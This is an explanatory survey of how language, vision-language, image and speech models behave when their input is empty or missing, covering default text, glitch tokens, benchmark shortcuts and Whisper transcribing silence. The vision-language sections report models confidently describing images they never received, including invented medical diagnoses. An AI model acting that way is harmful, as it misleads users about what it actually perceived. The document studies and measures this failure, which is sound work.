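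More than half of the samples from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, were about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Together these subjects made up 22.7% of the samples from Alibaba's Qwen and 19.9% of those from DeepSeek. They were least common in samples from Meta's Llama, whose most frequent subject was literature (9.1%). DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and under 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

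The texts also differed in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's, although the gap was smaller when a Google model rated them. A simple classifier identified the model family from a single text 80.4% of the time, and the exact model 49.6% of the time.

### From default output to training data

Training data is only one of several influences on a model's output, so these percentages can't be read directly as shares of that data. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because Alibaba trained it on many of them. There is some confirmation of a similar link for GPT-OSS, since OpenAI's model card describes training text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

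The openings themselves can affect the topics. For example, "Let's think step by step." often precedes a worked solution. Mathematics and programming were the most common topics after the conversational, reasoning and punctuation-only openings, while the research-summary openings led more often to medicine and biology. The training-average reading predicts this pattern. Kwon and Zou also split their openings into random halves and got nearly the same topics from each, but both halves contained all six styles, so a different set of styles could still change the percentages.

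The sampling method also affects which topics appear in the sample. Kwon and Zou used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. As *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) explains, this method picks only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds the threshold. If four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.07, the first three add up to 0.93, so the program never picks the fourth, and any topic that starts with it is missing from the sample. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* uses a more direct test, which gives models the beginnings of real training documents and compares their continuations with the originals. This only works for models with public training data, such as Pythia and GPT-Neo.

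Finally, all sixteen models had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) points out that this stage tunes models on a fixed format called the chat template, which marks the system, the user and the assistant. Kwon and Zou left the template out. Bare text resembles the web pages of earlier training, but post-training has changed the parameters, so text without the template is unfamiliar input for a chat model.

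With the template in place, models usually responded to the same openings with a short question about what the user wanted. The template also made the content less varied. When asked for a metaphor about time, fourteen models mostly called time a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

### Starting from the start token or the chat template

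*The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) gave several open models only the start token and recorded the most likely text. Llama 3 8B, a base model (one without post-training), wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer. OLMo 1.7 wrote a programming question in the style of a help forum. The author took Llama 3's question as a sign that Meta had mixed such exercises into its general training data, because they are rare on ordinary web pages. OLMo's developers say they did something similar.

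The inference failed for other models. JetMoE's developers also describe adding such data, but the model wrote the beginning of a C program. OpenHermes, which was further trained on instructions, code and mathematics, explained how to make a birdhouse. Google's Gemma repeated the start token endlessly.

The most likely text may also be atypical, just as the densest point of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies far from its samples. If 2% of training documents begin with "Question:" and no other first word begins more than 1%, a program that always picks the most likely token will begin every text with "Question:", even though 98% of the documents begin differently. The author therefore suggests sampling many texts from each model.

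In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training data is public, only the tokens that open a user's turn, so it wrote the user's message as well as the reply. Those tokens first appear in post-training. The researchers searched the 939,000 examples from the first post-training stage for the closest match to each generated text, and found that many of the texts were copies or near copies.

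The amount of copying found depends on how it is measured. One generated text repeated an arithmetic problem from the training set with different wrong answer options. It scored 0.70 when the texts were compared by character, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but 0.986 when they were compared by meaning, using an embedding model that turns each text into a vector. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be extracted. But they chose their cut-off of 0.95 by inspecting examples, and a new problem in a very common format might also exceed it. The near copies are good evidence of what kind of data the model learned from, but weaker evidence of how much it memorised.

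| Input | Typical output | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Start token only | Arithmetic question, forum post, C program | *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* |
| Neutral opening, no template | Programming, fiction, exam questions | Kwon and Zou |
| Neutral opening inside the template | A question about what the user wants | Kwon and Zou |
| Start of a user's turn, no user text | A user's request with a reply, often close to a training example | Barbero and colleagues |

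A language model has no single default output, because the tokens that start the text steer the output toward a particular part of the training data. Chat markers steer it especially strongly toward post-training examples.

The topics a model defaults to are also a poor guide to its ability. Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of samples, the lowest share of any family, but is not necessarily worse at legal tasks. The legal benchmark they cite in support is from 2023, two years before GPT-OSS came out, so the citation does not measure GPT-OSS's legal ability. Their general point is still sound, because a legal question supplies context that a neutral opening lacks.

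### Degenerate repetition

About 6.8% of Kwon and Zou's samples contained a loop. They call a text degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repetition makes up at least 5% of the output. More than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit, so the researchers cut each text where its loop began before labelling its topic.

DeepSeek looped in 1.9% of samples and Qwen in 10.3%. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting, such as the marks around code blocks. Its repeated phrases averaged 42 characters, compared with 250 for Qwen. Polite phrases typical of assistant replies, such as "let me know", appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's loops, so post-training can affect the output even without the template.

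Some loops contained what looked like training data. One DeepSeek loop contained a record with a mathematics question labelled as human and an answer labelled as GPT. Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised the record or invented it in a familiar format. Most of the social media links in the loops were invented, but one Llama sample contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

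Loops usually began late, after an average of 6,922 characters for GPT-OSS and 2,972 for DeepSeek. By then the model was continuing thousands of characters of its own text, so the near-empty opening can't be the immediate cause. Plausibly, each copy of a phrase becomes input and makes another copy more likely, as in a song chorus or a computer log. But Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the mechanism as unclear.

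Automatic scores can miss such failures, so a good score does not show that a model's unprompted text is coherent. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compared trained language models with simple programs that wrote ungrammatical word lists or loops. The programs matched or beat the trained models on two standard measures, the predictability of the text and the variety of its words.

### Definitions of the empty string

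In earlier experiments, models had to define a word that was missing from the prompt. In *Mapping the semantic void*, the forum contributor mwatkins (2023) used GPT-J, an early open model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-J looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, for each token. mwatkins replaced a token's embedding with a random point that matched no token and asked the model for a typical definition.

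Most token embeddings are about 1 unit from their average. For points much closer or much further away, GPT-J repeatedly gave definitions about groups, often "a person who is not a member of" some religion, clergy or royal family. Small round things and holes also recurred in the definitions.

Commenters objected that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, could produce this pattern. Suppose an earlier layer has added a vector of length 1 that marks a position as the word to be defined. If the embedding also has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction, rescaling their sum to length 1 leaves the marker with length 0.71. If the embedding has length 1,000, the marker shrinks to 0.001, and later layers can hardly detect it. An embedding close to zero leaves the marker intact but carries no information about the word. In both cases, the model has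 to write a definition without the information that identifies the word.

The author came to doubt this objection after asking GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks. That prompt contains only ordinary tokens, yet GPT-J answered "A person who is a member of a group." A follow-up on fifteen other open base models found many of the same answers.

The empty-string result rules out normalisation of unusual embeddings as the only cause. But the two experiments may leave the model with the same task, even though they remove the word in different ways. A dictionary definition of an unknown word often begins "a person who", and a program that always takes the most likely next token will begin that way every time. After "a member of the Church of", only a few continuations are likely, so even a very specific ending needs no special explanation. This version of the training-average reading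 is plausible, but only argument supports it, since the experiments did not count definitions in the training text.

Commenters also corrected the original post's claim that token embeddings occupy an unusual ring where two shells meet. A high-dimensional Gaussian cloud looks like a thin shell from any point, so the pattern is not evidence about how GPT-J was trained. These tests were informal and used models that are now old. Later research has focused on real tokens with poorly trained embeddings.

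### Under-trained tokens

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. A string that is common in this sample becomes a token even if it is rare in the model's training text. Other tokens are steps towards longer ones. For example, Qwen3.8's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", which seldom appears on its own.

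A token's input embedding starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it when the token occurs. If the token never occurs, the only change may come from weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step. If each step shrinks the embedding by one part in 100,000, it keeps 37% of its length after 100,000 steps.

Very short embeddings can reveal unused tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 of GPT-OSS's 201,088 tokens have such embeddings, and infers that these tokens probably never occurred in training. They include reserved markers and several raw byte values.

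A glitch token is a token that makes a language model behave strangely. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 in three vocabularies. One was "TheNitrome". OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when the prompt had a space between "The" and "Nitrome". Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

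The curry answer has no obvious link to the question or to training frequencies, so it looks like an artefact of a poorly trained vector. A model's uncertainty can still help identify glitch tokens, though it also picks out many normal ones. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for tokens that spread a model's next-token probabilities widely when it has to repeat them. On average across ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens selected were glitch tokens.

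*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In the paper's own tests, 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's failed at least one of the three tasks. These shares are far larger than the 0.5% of GPT-OSS tokens with very short embeddings, partly because a token can fail a task for reasons other than under-training. A model can be trained on a word many times and still miscount its letters.

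Tang and colleagues also repaired glitch tokens without changing the model. Their method searches for a different way to split each token's characters into tokens that the model handles well. Given the string "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts, but after the split it correctly described a library of icons. Across ten models, the method repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and caused no failures among normal tokens.

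Deleting the rules that create glitch tokens repaired only 37% of those tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, and it broke normal tokens that depended on the same rules. The targeted method's success suggests that these models often contain the relevant knowledge but cannot access it through the faulty token.

### Default images

Text-to-image systems have a similar problem with unfamiliar words. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. It defines default images as very similar pictures that appear in response to unrelated prompts. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face.

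The researchers first wrote prompts by hand and identified ten recurring images. They then analysed 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had made from 189,432 user prompts. Their program grouped pictures that looked alike and kept the groups whose prompts differed widely. Default images appeared here too, so they are not only a product of deliberately strange prompts.

Simonen and colleagues suggest that an unrecognised prompt leaves the system in regions of its internal space that correspond to generic or frequent patterns, and that memorised training images may strengthen the effect. They could not check this directly because Midjourney's model and training data are closed. Still, a system that ignored the prompt and sampled from everything it had learned should produce varied pictures, so the recurring woman resembles a language model's single most likely text more than a sample from its full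 range.

A recognised word usually overrides the default image. The researchers note that adding just "donald" to a prompt may make Donald Trump appear in the image. Most users write long prompts full of familiar words, so they may never see a default image. Those who do may not notice, because an attractive picture can seem more relevant to a prompt than it is.

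## Experiments that withhold the image from vision-language models

A vision-language model given a question without its image has more information than a language model given an empty prompt. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", for example, implies a chest X-ray and a broken bone. In *MIRAGE* (March 2026), Asadi and colleagues sent 200 such questions to leading commercial models without images.

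They define a mirage as a reply that describes visual details that do not exist, without expressing doubt or acknowledging an assumption. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds something false to a real situation, such as a dog that isn't in the street photograph it is describing. In a mirage there is no photograph, and everything the model says afterwards depends on an invented one. A mirage can still contain the right answer. If a patient forgets to attach a scan of a broken rib and the model describes a broken rib, the diagnosis is correct even though the model never saw the scan.

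### Mirage rates and the wording of the prompt

The 200 questions form a test called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories, including retinal photographs, tissue slides, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question without further instructions and used GPT-5 to check whether the reply mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%.

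The replies were specific but often inconsistent. GPT-5 said a missing image of a tissue slide showed kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro counted "ninety-eight" people in a missing image of a crowd. It also said that a newspaper in a missing image was in Spanish, but with less reasoning effort it said Chinese.

The mirage rate rose when the prompt implied more strongly that an image was there. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in benchmarks, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than through their developer APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of that difference. Part of the mirage rate therefore measures how readily a model accepts a false statement about its input. *I Don't Miss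 You, but I Do* (2026) uses a stricter design on two of its datasets, where the experimenters also delete any withheld input from the list of inputs in the instructions.

The judge's question is also looser than the definition. It covers whether the reply mentions a missing image or expresses doubt, but not whether the reply describes anything. A bare "Yes" would therefore count as a mirage, and a refusal to give medical advice might too.

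OpenAI reported a much lower rate for one of the same models, GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5 still gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, using one type of picture and with GPT-5's extended reasoning switched on. Still, such a large drop suggests that developers can train much of the behaviour away, at least for questions like the ones they test.

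Newer models have not generally done the same. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. In a quarter of the pairs, the image matched the question. In the rest, the image was black, came from an unrelated field, or was a different image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The paper reports mirages as a share of all pairs, including the matching ones, so its rates cannot exceed 75%. The table multiplies these rates by 4/3 to give mirages as a share of the non-matching pairs.

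| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 100% | 79% |

The first column counts replies that expressed no uncertainty, and the second counts invalid images that the model labelled as related to the question. Because these are different measures, the drop between them is only a rough guide. Still, the three stronger models could usually identify an image that did not fit the question when asked to, but answered anyway under an ordinary prompt. Llama 3.2 often failed to identify the mismatch even when asked.

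The first column probably overstates how often models invent pictures. A model asked about fluid in the lungs may accurately describe the other patient's X-ray, and a judge given only the reply will count this as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compared such a judge with one that also received a caption of the image. For their ten unmodified open models, mirage rates ranged from 70.0% to 97.9% without the caption and from 45.0% to 88.2% with it.

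For text-only trivia, Zhang and colleagues found that withholding low-confidence answers worked about as well as training a model to abstain. A similar filter does much worse on questions about images. Miah and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This score separated valid from invalid image-question pairs with an AUROC of 0.606, where guessing gives 0.5. When the question strongly suggests one answer, the model may keep giving that answer with or without the right image.

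Models also rarely decline to answer when part of the evidence is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made university-level exam questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a figure or introducing a contradiction. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. When the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 37.2% and 41.7%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that models do abstain when evidence is absent, and that degraded or contradictory evidence is harder for them. This seems to contradict Phantom-0, but "absent" in their benchmark usually means that only the relevant part of a figure or document was removed.

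### Diagnoses from absent scans

One invented answer shows little about what else a model might have answered, so Asadi and colleagues sent Gemini-3-Pro each of five medical requests 200 times. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program picks. Each prompt said that one image was attached, though none was, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. The requests were for a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide.

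The most common diagnosis categories included "normal" and one that combined empty replies, refusals and replies that mentioned the missing image. But diseases together were much more common than normal findings, and some, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack called STEMI, need urgent treatment. If an upload fails without warning, a model could therefore diagnose a healthy person with one of these diseases.

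Asadi and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards alarming findings. Ahmed and colleagues adopt a simpler explanation, that models reproduce the average of their training data, where disease is common because people publish medical images that show something noteworthy. Suppose that 80 out of 100 captioned mole photographs in a training set showed disease. A model that diagnosed disease in 80% of cases where the photograph was missing would match its training data, even though most people's moles are harmless. The prompt's wording may add to this effect, since someone who asks for a "final diagnosis" probably has a reason to worry. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither paper compares how often models invent disease with how often disease appears in the training images.

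### The mirage score

Benchmarks are supposed to measure how well a model understands images. To find out how much of a benchmark result depends on the images, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On six benchmarks, two of which use video, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

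Lucky guesses raise the mirage score even when the text doesn't give the answer away. A model that scores 45% without images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 45/60 = 0.75. If every question has four options, random guessing alone earns 25%. Subtracting this from both figures gives (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 20/35, or about 0.57. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that answers 80% correctly with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/80, or about 0.63, although it got no information from the text.

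The same correction applies to MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. The accuracies come from counts the paper reports for its benchmark-cleaning procedure.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

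These figures don't quite fit the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images. That would require every mirage score to be above 0.5, but Gemini-3-Pro's is 0.49 here and 0.47 on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run, though they suggest that the strongest of these three models relied more on images than the average implies.

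Accuracy without images is also weak evidence of whether a model has invented a picture. The instructions on the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to choose exactly one option, so it could not decline without disobeying them. A model that detected the missing image could earn the same score by guessing from the text.

### A text-only radiology model

A benchmark may also contain patterns unrelated to its subject. Asadi and colleagues looked for such patterns in ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the large commercial models in the comparison and the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled the reference explanations and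 included visual findings.

The extra training is a more likely explanation than leaked test answers, which are unlikely because Alibaba released the original Qwen model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared. If the people or programs that wrote the questions tended to make the correct option longer or more precise, for instance, 100,000 examples would be enough for the model to learn that pattern. Neither the radiologists nor the commercial models received this training.

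The result therefore shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without ever having processed an X-ray, and that a convincing written explanation doesn't prove that it has processed one. It doesn't show that a small language model can do a radiologist's job, and the model would probably lose most of its advantage on new questions with different patterns.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

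The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, tests every model under comparison without images and removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. For GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (a general academic test), 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

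B-Clean deletes some questions only because a model guessed the right answer without the image. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would delete nearly half of the questions that require the image. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because B-Clean tends to keep questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

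The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% while Gemini-2.5-Pro moved from 68.0% to 68.2%, which put Gemini-2.5-Pro ahead by about five questions. The same two models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM, where the new gap was about ten questions. GPT-5.1's lead on MMMU-Pro clearly shrank, but the new gaps are too small to establish a new ranking.

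### Accuracy when models are told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. When they added to GPT-5.1's instructions that the image had been removed and that it should give its best guess and a reason, its accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Accuracy was higher without the announcement in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 about once in a thousand tries, so the effect is probably real for this model and wording.

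The researchers infer that the model relies cautiously on the question's text when told to guess, but behaves as though the image were there when nobody mentions that it is missing. In the second case, they suggest, constructing a plausible picture gives the model access to associations it would otherwise miss. Whatever the cause, accuracy was higher without the warning, so the usual check underestimates how many questions models can answer from text.

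The evidence for a separate mode is weaker because the added text changed several things at once. It included a statement that the image was gone and requests for a guess and a reason, and it conflicted with an earlier instruction to answer from the image. Any of these changes could have made the model more cautious or led it to reason differently, even if it imagined no picture in the other condition.

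Leaked benchmark material could also explain the gap. The questions and answers are public, and Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the instructions named the benchmark. An ordinary test prompt may help a model recall patterns from similar questions in its training data, and an instruction to guess may interfere with this. The model would then have two ways of answering, as the researchers propose, but the more accurate one would be more like recalling training data than seeing an image.

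An experiment could separate these explanations. If recall causes the gap, it should disappear on new, unpublished questions. If the wording causes it, the gap should shrink when the prompt neutrally notes that no image is attached and doesn't ask the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the mechanism from outputs alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) use internal activity to argue that some mirages come from word associations and others from false visual content.

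### Whether models use the images they receive

Many reactions to the study merged the claim that benchmarks can be answered without images with the claim that models ignore the images they are given. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper "damning" and concluded from the text-only radiology result that something is "deeply wrong". The reply *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) blames the design of the benchmarks, which lets models reach the correct answer from text alone, and rejects the popular account that models bypass their visual input completely. Asadi and colleagues think it likely that models sometimes ignore images, but do not claim that models never use them.

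Comparing accuracy with and without images cannot settle the second claim. The model that scores 45% without images and 60% with them might answer 45 of every 100 questions correctly from the text alone and use the image only for the other 15 it gets right. Or it might use every image and, for 45 questions, reach the same answer it would have reached from the text alone.

B-Clean provides better evidence, although it was built for another purpose. None of the three models answered any of the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the image, but with it they answered 67.1% to 72.8% correctly. Rerunning the models without the images would produce some correct answers by chance, but far fewer, so the images must have changed most of the answers. The result for MicroVQA is much less clear, because with the images the models scored 15.4% to 23.2% on the remaining questions, close to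 the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

The benefit of images also varies by subject. Across the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues tested, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. A model must use its images to gain 77 points from them, but a gain of 1.2 points could mean that the model ignored the image, that it couldn't interpret it, or that the question already gave away the answer.

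Models sometimes infer an image's contents from the question, even when they receive a real image. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the correct picture with another of the same kind, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the new picture supported the question 37.5% of the time. In one case, the question was which bright white structures form an X. The new picture did not show these structures, but the model identified them as the vertebrae of the spine.

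### Training models to decline

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues attributed mirages to the training objective. They based this on two facts already described: a model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible training penalty, and ordinary training never defines the right output for an invalid image. Their method, TIDE, addresses each problem in a separate stage.

The first stage makes ignoring the image costly. In the theoretical version, the advantage of an image v for an answer a is

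A(v) = log p(a | question, v) − log p(a | question, no image)

and the model pays a penalty unless the correct image has a larger advantage than the wrong ones:

penalty = −log [ exp A(correct) / Σ exp A(each candidate) ]

In the bus example, "red" has a probability of 0.90 with the double-decker, 0.05 with the school bus and 0.05 with the coach. The probability without an image, 0.645, appears in every term and cancels, so the fraction is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90 and the penalty is 0.11. A model that ignores images gives all three the same advantage, so its fraction is 1/3 and its penalty is 1.10.

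Because the no-image term cancels, this stage doesn't train the model on what to say when the image is missing. The second stage does, by showing each training question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from an unrelated field. The target is the normal answer for the correct image and a refusal for the other three.

The researchers trained ten open models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. The models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images before training and on 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

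| Image | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From an unrelated field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages occur when the model is given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A model can recognize a black rectangle without reading the question, but to reject the wrong X-ray it has to work out what the question requires and find that the image lacks it. People also find these cases difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such examples, compared with 13 of 140 black images.

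False refusals varied a lot from run to run. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused most often. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that refused 44.3% of valid questions and had an accuracy of 35.9%, compared with 52.9% for the untrained model. Lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal can prevent some false refusals after training. In one Qwen run, it reduced them from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

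Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate before training fell with model size, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. Training still helped the two larger models, lowering their rates to about 10%. It also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less sensitive to prompt wording. An instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

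A separate filter can block mirages without retraining the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a filter that measured how well the image matched the question achieved about the same mirage rate as the trained model. But it answered fewer valid questions correctly (38.4% compared with 45.4%), because a filter can discard answers but not improve them.

The experiments support the second stage much better than the first. The theorem about the first stage covers the penalty described above, but when Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with that penalty, mirages stayed near their original level. The version they used instead, which compares internal representations of the question and the image, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when applied alone. They had predicted that the first stage would not be enough by itself, and the failure fits their claim that models need explicit training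 on invalid images.

Learning to decline did not make the models better at reading valid images. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% afterwards, a difference within sampling error. Most of the other tests used the same three types of invalid image as the training, so they provide limited evidence about new kinds of failure. But training on the second stage alone also changed how Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded to blurred images, which were not among those types. Its refusals rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as the researchers blurred valid images more heavily, so the model had learned to do more than recognise a black rectangle.

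## Experiments with silent audio and empty robot instructions

Responses to silent audio and empty robot instructions are easier to score than replies about missing images. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, and a robot given no instruction should stay still. Researchers can therefore count any words or movement as errors, although they disagree about how small an output to count.

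### How Whisper can write a sentence over silence

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio with matching text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper's large-v3 version. Whisper works on 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings to that length. An encoder converts each window into vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, like a language model that also takes the encoder's vectors as input.

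When a speaker says "thanks for coming", the sound largely determines the third word. The hum of a fan does little to make one word more likely than another, so if the audio window contains nothing else, the decoder relies on patterns in the transcripts it was trained on. Once it has written "thanks for", a likely next token is "watching".

Whisper can indicate silence with a no-speech token, and by default the program discards the transcript when that token's probability exceeds 0.6. But Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the same decoder produces both the text and this probability, so the check is not independent. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for this check.

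In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues ran two speech recognisers on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper large-v3 produced some output for 99.97% of the clips, while Conformer-CTC, which has a different design, did so for 13.5%. A CTC model labels each short slice of audio with either a token or a "blank", so it can label every slice blank and produce no text. The comparison supports the explanation based on the decoder, though the two models also differ in their training data.

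### Invented text in speech and noise

In an often-cited 2024 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language impairment. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, so the errors affect people with aphasia more.

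In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech. The clips contained environmental sounds, artificial noise or silence, and excluded music and anything tagged as containing a voice. Whisper produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. This is compatible with Koenecke's 1% because people are talking for much of an AphasiaBank clip.

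The ten most common outputs accounted for half of the invented texts. "Thank you" alone made up 24.8%, and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Barański and colleagues attribute this to training on video transcripts. Another common output was a credit to Amara, a subtitling community. Subtitlers may well put thanks and credits over closing music, which would teach a model to pair those words with audio that has no speech. The training-average reading predicts this kind of result.

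However, some outputs depended on the sound, because clips without speech can still contain information that the decoder turns into words. "Meow" was among the more common outputs, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that Whisper transcribed a barking dog as the word "dog" four times.

The length of a clip also mattered, for less obvious reasons. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. When an altered clip produced text, the text usually differed from the original clip's. The length of a noise gives no information about what anyone said, so this looks like an artefact of how the sound fills Whisper's input window. Training clips of different lengths may also have been paired with different kinds of text.

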